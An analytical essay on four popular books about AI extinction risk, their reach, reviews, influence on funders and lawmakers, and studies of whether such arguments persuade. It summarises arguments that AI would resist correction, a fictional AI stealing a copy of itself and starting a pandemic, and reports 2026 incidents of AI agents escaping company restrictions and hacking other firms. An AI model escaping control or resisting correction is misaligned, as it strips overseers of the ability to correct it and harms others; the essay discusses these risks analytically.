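# Popular books on AI risk and their effect on elite and public opinion

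## The four books, their arguments and their reception

Since 2014, several writers have published general-audience books arguing that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. The best known are *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by Brian Christian, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their readers include people with power over how AI develops. Although the books are well known, it is hard to establish whether, or how, they change what those people and the wider public think.

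A book matters in this way only if it reaches people, changes what they believe, and through that change leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as fund research, back a law or change career. It can easily fail at any of these steps, because people buy books and leave them unread, finish them unpersuaded, or agree with them and do nothing differently. Most of the public data on the four books concern reach, and they count purchases or video views, which are poor measures of how many people read the books.

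Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity, leaving people alive but without any say in what happens.

### What the authors argue

Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when *Superintelligence* came out. He asks how people who build a machine much cleverer than themselves can make sure it does what they want. His argument rests mainly on two claims, which Brundage explains in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is logically possible for a mind as able as Einstein's to want only to count blades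 of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. So a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would probably have reason to resist correction, whatever the goal was. Kind-sounding instructions are no protection. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that is told to keep people "safe and happy" and seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

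Bostrom also thought the change might come fast. He modelled the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, that effort rises with its ability. Growth could then become explosive and leave one project far ahead of every other.

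Bostrom's prose is academic and heavily qualified. In the preface he says that he expects to have made many mistakes, and that he wrote the book for an earlier version of himself, which he admits may be a small market. He mainly wants people to do research now on how to control superintelligence, even if it is decades away.

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* he traces the danger to researchers' usual definition of success, a machine that achieves a fixed objective as well as possible. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective is always incomplete, and a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. Russell instead proposes a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are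 and learn about them from human behaviour.

Russell shows why this uncertainty is useful with the example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. As far as the robot can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to the owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of +10, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the booking and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner blocks the plan in the 40% of cases where its value is negative. In the other 60% the average value is +30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, and the robot does best by letting the owner decide. A robot already certain of the value would gain nothing by asking. The result depends on the owner judging the plan correctly, and people often misjudge what is good for them. Russell's tone is calm and drily funny. He writes for the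 general public, but his request is really to his colleagues, who would have to rebuild their field on this basis.

Christian is a science writer, and *The Alignment Problem* is closer to reporting than to advocacy. He interviewed researchers and collected failures of existing systems: software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas, and a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling for points instead of finishing the race. In each case the system followed its data or its scoring rule and produced a result its makers did not want. Christian treats these failures and the fear of uncontrollable future systems as parts of one problem. He writes for curious readers with no technical training.

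Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and Soares is its president. MIRI spent about two decades on technical research into safe AI before turning to public warnings. They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." In a passage that MIRI (2025) reprinted in a fundraising appeal, they say this is not hyperbole and that they hope to rally both "key decision-makers and regular people". Soares put the book's length at about 60,000 words in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*.

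*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review by Kraus (2025) for the security and law site Lawfare, sets out the steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Engineers grow a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its performance improves, and nobody can read those numbers and work out how it will behave. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, in the way that a chess program defends its queen. Those wants need not match what the trainers had in mind. Evolution, for example, favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and it produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep humans around, and it would win any conflict because it would think faster, copy itself in minutes and invent technology that nobody had foreseen. Three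 chapters tell this as a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

### How many people the books reached

The fullest sales figures are for *Superintelligence*, and they come from its author's employer, the University of Oxford. *AI*, a case study that Oxford submitted to the national assessment of British research, reports over 250,000 copies sold worldwide and translations into 31 languages. It also states that the book had "reached over 7,000,000 people". That number is the sum of two view counts that the case study gives for Bostrom's TED talk as of October 2020, 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube. It therefore counts views of a talk, not individual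 people or readers of the book. The case study was meant to demonstrate influence, so Oxford had good reason to choose a generous measure. Even so, the talk had 28 views for every copy sold, which suggests that many more people encountered Bostrom's argument through the talk than through the book.

Sales totals for the other three books are not public. *The Alignment Problem* won a science communication award from the US National Academies in 2022, which is better evidence that it was well regarded than that it was widely read.

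The 2025 book entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of 5 October 2025 in eighth place, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an unofficial archive. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recorded at the time that it also took seventh place on the combined print and e-book list. A week later it was no longer in the hardcover top fifteen, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025). By comparison, Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which was one place above it on the 5 October hardcover list, had by then been on that list for 78 weeks.

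The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* uses a different source, sales data from Circana BookScan. The book was thirteenth on its hardcover list for the week ending 20 September, according to the longer copy at WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*, which has the same top ten as Publishers Weekly (2025). Five of the twelve titles above it were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the *Times* ranks separately, so the two lists agree more closely than they seem to.

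MIRI and its supporters worked hard for those places. When preorders opened in May 2025, Bensinger's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* told MIRI's followers that preorders count as first-week sales. He estimated that 10,000 would probably put the book on the list and 20,000 almost certainly would. He asked for individual purchases because bulk orders do not help. MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offered buyers online events with the authors and invited designers to compete to produce advertisements. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI employee peterbarnett (2025) asked people to buy only copies that someone would read. MIRI later told its supporters that without them the book might never have made the list.

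None of this was improper, but a debut ranking measures early purchases and is almost no evidence of persuasion. People who preorder a book have not yet read it, and in this case many of them already agreed with it. The *Times* compiles its lists from confidential reports by bookstores, and *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026) describes authors trying to engineer a big first week as far back as the 1960s. Since 1995 the newspaper has printed a dagger beside titles that reached the list through bulk sales, but it has no mark for books that members of a committed community buy one copy each. A ranking can still widen a book's reach. The literary historian Laura McGrath told Horowitz-Ghazi that a place on the list tends to generate further sales. The book's quick exit from the hardcover list suggests that the boost there was modest, though that list leaves out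 e-books and audiobooks.

The book also reached people through translations and interviews. By June 2026 it was out in seven languages besides English, with German and Mandarin editions expected, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). Interviews with the authors had drawn millions of views by the end of 2025, by MIRI's count, though the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. As with Bostrom, probably far more people heard the authors talk than read the book.

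### What reviewers made of the arguments

Brundage thought *Superintelligence* was by far the best work on its subject and much more rigorous than what had come before. After Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, columnists tried to debunk them by pointing to the limits of the AI of the day. Brundage objected that this missed Bostrom's point, which was that control is hard enough to justify starting decades early. If he was right, many people learned of the book through a version of its argument that Bostrom had not made, so the book's wide reach did little to help his actual argument. Brundage also had criticisms of his own, chiefly that the closing chapters offer few concrete policy proposals. He later joined Bostrom's institute, where Oxford's case study lists him as a research fellow from July 2016.

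The sharper doubts Brundage reports concern the fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for skill at many separate tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, looked at how funding for a technology relates to its later progress and found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link, which weakens the idea that more effort would bring an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, suggested that the complexity that limits human brains might also limit machines, though he endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book ten years later.

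Reviewers disagreed about whether *Human Compatible* made its case. Ian Sample, in the *Guardian*, found Russell's argument convincing. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote in *Nature* that Russell had not shown that the machines he warned about would ever arrive. Leslie also doubted that a machine capable of wrecking the planet by taking its orders literally deserved to be called intelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis responds directly to this second doubt by separating skill at reaching goals from good sense about which goals to have. *The Alignment Problem* was better received, and David Shaywitz praised it in the *Wall Street Journal* as a subtle treatment of a fashionable subject. peterbarnett, the MIRI employee, liked parts of Christian's and Russell's books but thought the 2025 book much better at conveying how real and urgent the problem is.

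MIRI described press reaction to the 2025 book as "polarized". The *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* put it among their best books of the year, while others dismissed it, some because of its tone and title. Kraus took the argument seriously but found it unproven. He accepts that alignment may be very hard, but points out that evolution had no engineers to pause the process, run tests and make changes, and that present AI systems might help to align their successors. He also distinguishes intelligence from power. With better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, he writes, a real AI like Sable might struggle to steal a copy of itself or start a pandemic. He doubts that the world would stay as passive on the way to superintelligence as it does in the Sable chapters, where nobody does serious safety testing and intelligence agencies blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus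 still sees reason for concern, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested that last objection. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), recounts that agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Containment failed, much as it does in the Sable chapters. But OpenAI had publicly acknowledged by the end of July that its agents were responsible, whereas in the story nobody ever suspects an AI.

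## How the books reached funders, executives and legislators

Elite opinion means the views of people with unusual power over AI, such as funders, executives, researchers and legislators, and a few of the books' readers are in this group. Persuading one person with a large budget may matter more than persuading a hundred thousand ordinary readers. Some of these influential readers have left a record of what they read and what they did next. The record is longest for *Superintelligence*, partly because Bostrom's university looked for such evidence.

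### What Oxford claimed for *Superintelligence*

Oxford wrote its case study for the 2021 national research assessment, which grades research partly on its effects outside academia and helps decide how much public money each university receives. This gave Oxford an incentive to list evidence of its research's effects without looking for other causes of the same events.

The University of Oxford claims that the book "sparked a worldwide debate" and changed how the public thinks. Its evidence consists of video views and testimonials. Dozens of people said publicly that the book had changed their view of AI risk, and one wrote of wanting to switch fields to work on controlling AI. Some readers felt persuaded, but Oxford gathered these remarks from social media, where people whose views hadn't changed had little reason to post. It also counted people who had only listened to Bostrom, and it does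 not say whether anyone switched fields.

The parliamentary evidence concerns Bostrom and his colleagues more than the book. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, testified to a House of Commons committee in March 2016, and the committee recommended a standing commission on AI. Bostrom testified in October 2017 to a House of Lords committee, which recommended more money for PhD places in AI and said that researchers applying for grants should show they understood how others might misuse their work. The testimony and the recommendations are on the public record, but Oxford infers the link between them, using words such as "informed" and "following", although committees hear many witnesses. None of the recommendations it quotes mentions superintelligence, and extra PhD places could just as easily speed up AI development.

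Oxford also lists contacts with industry. Bostrom spoke at Google DeepMind in September 2014, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong later wrote a paper with a DeepMind researcher on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Oxford gives no evidence that the book led to this collaboration.

Its best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and since renamed Coefficient Giving, which had committed $114,813,767 since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. Its chief executive had named *Superintelligence* among his reasons for taking those risks seriously, and one of its programme officers told Oxford by email that Bostrom's work had fed directly into its decisions. However, the $115 million is the total for the whole cause, and crediting the book with all of it assumes that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent nothing. The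 relevant measure is the book's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Bostrom had never published it.

### Musk, Gates and Karnofsky

In August 2014 Elon Musk posted: "Worth reading Superintelligence. We need to be super careful with AI." GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recorded that he had since given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, to pass on to researchers. As a student some twenty years earlier, Musk had already put AI on a list of five things that would most affect humanity's future. The book may have turned this general interest into a definite fear, which would fit the order of events, or it may simply have given him something to recommend.

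Bill Gates recommended the book in 2015, but the available evidence doesn't show that this led to any grant or decision. Oxford lists his endorsement without mentioning either.

Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy chief executive whom Oxford cites, wrote a much fuller account of how he went from sceptic to advocate. He summarised the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

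He had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but held back because hardly any experts endorsed them. He assumed that AI researchers had a good rebuttal and weren't bothering to state it. His best guess was that they expected people to build advanced AI as a "tool" that supplies answers for humans to act on, rather than an "agent" that pursues goals itself. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he began to suspect that most of them had never thought about the question. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a small investigation. In June, shortly before the book came out, he wrote that useful work was probably going undone, and that if so he hoped to make AI risk a priority.

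Karnofsky calls the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it the "most dramatic update" in his thinking. Public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real alignment problem. Karnofsky found the critics' objections weak, and he came across no AI researcher who made the argument about tools and agents that he had made himself. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

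The text seems to have done little to persuade Karnofsky, who learned more from the book's reception. He had skimmed it before release and found it clearer and more careful than MIRI's writing but much the same in substance, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. When they did neither, he gave up his theory that a hidden rebuttal existed.

He names other causes as well:

- A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015, which he calls another major update.
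- What he learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning, two methods of training AI. They made agents look easier to build than he had thought, and made it look harder to see how a system reaches its decisions.
- His growing respect for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took up AI risk early.
- A new willingness to back risky, long-term projects.
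- Improvements in how MIRI ran itself.

During 2015 Karnofsky also came to think that transformative AI might arrive sooner. The attention the book attracted made him slightly less inclined to fund the cause, because he wondered whether the field still needed his money. In 2016 he decided that it did, and announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for the year.

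Some of the grants would probably have come without Bostrom's book, though later. Open Philanthropy lists conversations with MIRI's staff and donors going back to 2011, and Karnofsky was already leaning towards the cause in June 2014. Deep learning would also have advanced without the book. But the causes Karnofsky lists are not independent. If the book's success helped draw people to the Puerto Rico meeting, it did more than his list suggests. If it brought the decision forward by a year or two, its counterfactual effect would be that much earlier funding, worth much less than $115 million. Early money may still have made a large difference, since MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of only about $1 million a year when GiveWell looked at them in 2015.

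### Whether the book encouraged people to build AI

Some people who share Bostrom's fears suspect that publishing the book was a mistake. A reader who accepts that one project could get far ahead of all the others might fund safety research, or might try to build advanced AI first and do it safely. Musk did both. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, sixteen months after recommending the book, and it became one of the fastest developers of advanced AI. He later started a second AI company, xAI.

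The evidence that *Superintelligence* led Musk to give $10 million to safety research is no stronger than the evidence that it led him to OpenAI. Both claims rest on the same post, which he wrote before the donation and before the company was founded. Anyone who credits the book with the donation should therefore accept that it may share the blame for OpenAI. The usual reply, which is fair, is that nobody can isolate the book's part in OpenAI's founding. Musk cared about AI long before 2014 and might well have started a company anyway, perhaps one with no interest in safety, and success in deep learning was also drawing people and money into the field. But the book's part in the donation is equally hard to isolate.

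### Russell and Christian

Russell influenced some of the same people, but much of that influence came before *Human Compatible*. Karnofsky cited his opinion as evidence in 2016, three years before the book appeared. Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. As a leading AI scientist and textbook author, he would have been an obvious choice for both anyway, so it is hard to say what the book added. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, mentions Russell as a signer of the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months, but does not mention his book.

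Christian is a writer, so if he reached anyone powerful, it was probably through his book or talks about it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, named *The Alignment Problem* among the books that inspired him in 2021. The book therefore reached someone with a very large AI budget, but as with Gates, a recommendation doesn't show that it influenced any decisions.

### Brad Sherman and the 2025 book

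MIRI reported in December 2025 that several members of Congress had said Yudkowsky and Soares's book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI did not name them and was asking for donations at the time. It said it did not know how much of this would lead to action. It also said its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier.

The book was not solely responsible for that, because attitudes in Congress had begun to shift before it came out. MIRI's chief executive had already given a written statement to a Senate forum on AI in 2023 (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement*). At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI (U.S. Congress 2025). At the same hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats facing the country, according to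 Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

The clearest public case is Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California. In January 2026 he held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, according to MIRI's newsletter. He also wrote a bill. His office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* says that the book's title sums up the risk and that Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Soares, who co-wrote the book. No one has shown a comparable link between *Superintelligence* and a piece of legislation.

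Sherman was already worried about AI before the books came out. Sherman (2007), in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, warned that engineers might create intelligence beyond a human being's and called the issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". The text on his website is a version he updated in October 2013, which also predates all four books. He had given a similar warning to graduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2005. Some AI safety advocates learned this only after he held up the book, and were dismayed that nobody had contacted him years earlier.

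The bill also follows Sherman's old ideas more closely than the book's. In 2007 he said he had urged the Pentagon's research agency to build powerful computers that lacked self-awareness, "or at least ambition". The 2026 bill would fund research into detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems. It would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Sherman's office calls a future pause unlikely. When he described the book to UCLA graduates in June 2026, he told them that a self-aware AI would find humanity "annoying and threatening" (Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a very capable system with goals that leave no room for people, whether or not it is self-aware or finds them annoying. Sherman had already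 held the underlying belief for two decades, and the book gave him a memorable title, an expert to consult and perhaps some encouragement.

### The superintelligence bans of 2026

Other legislators went much further than Sherman. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal agency set safety rules, and seek international agreements to do the same. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

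The American bill comes close to what Yudkowsky and Soares asked for, but neither sponsor mentions their book in the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They point to that summer's AI escapes. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents had worked together to break the company's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta had admitted to similar escapes. Sanders and Casar also quote the companies' past promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous, and say that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

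Casar and Sanders gave the same reasons elsewhere. In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar spoke of companies admitting "that their models have escaped human control". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Sanders made a similar point after a public warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Sanders said the people building the technology admit that it could threaten humanity's future, and "that is why" he would introduce the ban. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, thought Coxon's resignation had turned a growing willingness to voice such fears into "an avalanche" (*AI #185*). Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those endorsing the bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Cappelletti gave it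 long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed the same pattern. The bill, from a Democrat and a Republican, would require large AI companies to build a way to shut down their systems. Its sponsors unveiled it days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*). At a House roundtable in April, members had already voiced concern about Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model could apparently hack major institutions. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) quotes Eli Crane, a Republican, asking whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

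Legislators cite whatever they expect to persuade colleagues and voters, and a real break-in does that better than a book. The sponsors' silence about the book does not rule out that it influenced them or whoever drafted the text. In Sanders's case, however, there is some evidence that it did not. In the summer of 2025, before the book came out, he was already describing a "doomsday scenario" in which people lose control of AI, and he said he had spoken that day to a knowledgeable person who feared it. Those remarks appear in *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that at a panel in April 2026 he relied on a 2023 statement in which scientists and AI executives ranked extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war. For a briefing in September, Common Dreams reported, he chose the Nobel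 laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but neither of the book's authors.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may also have helped less directly, by making the subject respectable. *Today might be my last birthday*, a forum post by an advocate of government action, lists things that make it easier to get people's attention, including the scientists' statement, Hinton's Nobel Prize and important people's endorsements of the book. Karnofsky described something similar a decade earlier, when other people's reactions to another book influenced him more than the book itself.

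## Whether the arguments change readers' and listeners' minds

Karnofsky and Sherman had each thought about AI for years before the books they praised came out, so their praise is little evidence of how a book affects someone new to the subject. The best test would be to give one of the four books to a random half of a group and compare the two halves some months later. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, even with an excerpt. Researchers have instead questioned people who heard an author speak, read a short argument or finished a long essay.

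### The Harvard book talk

The closest thing to a test of a book took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, when Soares spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 13-minute talk, a conversation of about 35 minutes and 13 minutes of audience questions. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, led the conversation and raised objections. The audience therefore heard an author defend his book, and the survey had no question about whether they had read it.

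About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or disempowerment just as permanent and severe, if the companies building it carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the median could only move in large jumps. Most respondents (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

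The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as anyone else. They probably mostly kept their estimates because they had already heard Soares's arguments and made up their minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have found some of the objections stronger, such as the point that a system trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. But the numbers are small. Only two experts changed their estimates, and the 60% of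 near-newcomers who raised theirs were nine people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they knew before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with that title, and their average estimate was already over 50% before it began. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. Without a control group, it is unclear how many answers would have changed after an hour on another topic, or how many people raised their estimate because the speaker was in the room. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study, and gave the talk. In the study's favour, the survey was anonymous, and the paper reports the researchers' lower estimates even though they don't support the book's argument.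 It is reasonable to conclude that an hour with the author changed some interested newcomers' minds that evening, but there was no follow-up to show whether the change lasted.

### Short arguments, articles and videos

People with no special interest in the subject moved much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one short argument and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. On average, estimates rose by 1.3 points, about a fifth of the rise at Harvard.

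Even that small rise may not be due to persuasion. One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Respondents found it the third most compelling of the eleven, and it ranked ninth at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

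In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. These numbers are very small. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, perhaps because Soares was there to answer him. A book gives its author the same advantage, since Yudkowsky and Soares can choose which objections to raise and reply to each. Readers who then turn to a hostile review are more like those first 40 people, who saw counterarguments without replies.

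Much of the data looks like noise. For example, one respondent rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People also gave lower estimates when they had to click on a range than when they used a slider or typed a number. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and its ranking of the arguments deserves little weight. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand ranked highest. Arguments about AI as a new and badly motivated agent, which are the core of Bostrom's case and of Yudkowsky and Soares's, ranked lower. The appeal to expert opinion came last. It cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%, but the average respondent had started at 24%, so some may have just lowered their estimates towards the experts' number.

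An earlier study found a much larger effect. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, showed news articles and videos about AI to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Georgiadis also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants on average. That figure counts people who added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it up the list, without subtracting those who moved it down.

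A good video may well persuade better than a paragraph, but Georgiadis had no control group, and her participants answered the same question just before and just after watching, so they could easily guess what she was looking for. Given the result for the music argument, it is hard to attribute the 6.8-point rise to the video's content without knowing how much an irrelevant video would have changed the answers.

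### Whether the effect lasts

The best evidence on whether these arguments change minds comes from a 2016 experiment on the blog Slate Star Codex. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, asked about three thousand readers to read one of five essays. Four were about AI risk, including one called *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*. The fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, was a placebo. The last digit of each reader's birth date decided which essay they got. Because nobody chooses their birth date, the groups should have been alike except in what they read, and readers could still identify their group a month later.

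Readers' concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Together, the AI essays did significantly better than the placebo, but any differences among the four were too small to detect. After a month, about two-thirds of the gain remained. Alexander also asked about steps in the argument. Before reading, people already tended to think that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity (6.8 out of 10). They were less sure that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 (5.7) or that it would become superintelligent within a year (4.8). The essays raised those two scores only to 5.9 and 5.2, so they did little to settle the doubts Hanson and others had raised about the fast takeoff in Bostrom's book.

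About 60% of these readers said they already knew the subject at least fairly well, and they were reading a blog whose author they presumably liked. One commenter suggested that some of them were just being polite. More than a third did not return for the second survey. Still, the experiment had a placebo, random groups and a follow-up, all of which the Harvard survey lacked. The experiment's results only weakly support the Harvard finding about newcomers. Readers with little familiarity moved by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for everyone, but Alexander did not think the difference meant much.

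AI experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each a passage to read. One passage was an essay by Russell that is not part of *Human Compatible*, and another was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. The experts liked Russell's essay best. Their concern rose slightly overall, but the rise could have been due to chance, and their responses were similar whichever passage they read. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

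Field found that 63% of these experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two claims on which Bostrom's argument rests, or knew it only by name. In 2014, Karnofsky's friends had told him much the same about their colleagues. Experts who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risk overstated. This could be because the argument persuades people who learn it, or because people who are already worried seek it out.

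Alexander's method would work for a book without needing many people. Suppose estimates of extinction risk typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, and reading the book raises them by 6. An experiment with about 270 people in each group would then have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If half the recipients never opened their copy, the average effect would halve and each group would need about 1,100 people. Either experiment would cost far less than promoting a bestseller.

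### Why polls cannot pick out the readers

Without such an experiment, it is tempting to look for a book's effect in national polls. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that all 250,000 copies of *Superintelligence* had gone to different American adults, that all of them read it, and that each raised their estimate of extinction risk by 12 points, like the near-newcomers at Harvard. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so the national average would rise by

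250,000 × 12 ÷ 265,000,000 ≈ 0.01 points.

Polls usually report the share of people who are concerned about AI. If all 250,000 readers went from unconcerned to concerned, that share would rise by less than a tenth of a point. This is too little to detect in a typical national poll of about 1,100 people, which has a margin of error of around 4 points.

Flat polls do not show that a book failed to persuade its readers. To raise the national average by one point, about 22 million adults would each have to shift by 12. If each of the seven million views of Bostrom's TED talk had come from a different American, and each viewer had moved as far as Harvard's near-newcomers, the average would have risen by only about 0.3 points. Any effect that shows up in a poll must therefore have spread through interviews, news and conversation, mostly to people who never opened the book, and it would have weakened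 on the way. If every adult had read one of AI Impacts's short arguments and responded like its respondents, the average would have risen by 1.3 points, which is still too small for most polls to detect.

### Public opinion before and after the 2025 book

Polls can still show whether opinion moved at about the right time. Few surveys have repeated the same question about AI for long enough to compare the answers, according to Our World in Data. One exception is YouGov's question about how concerned Americans are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November, and MarketingProfs reported that the figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

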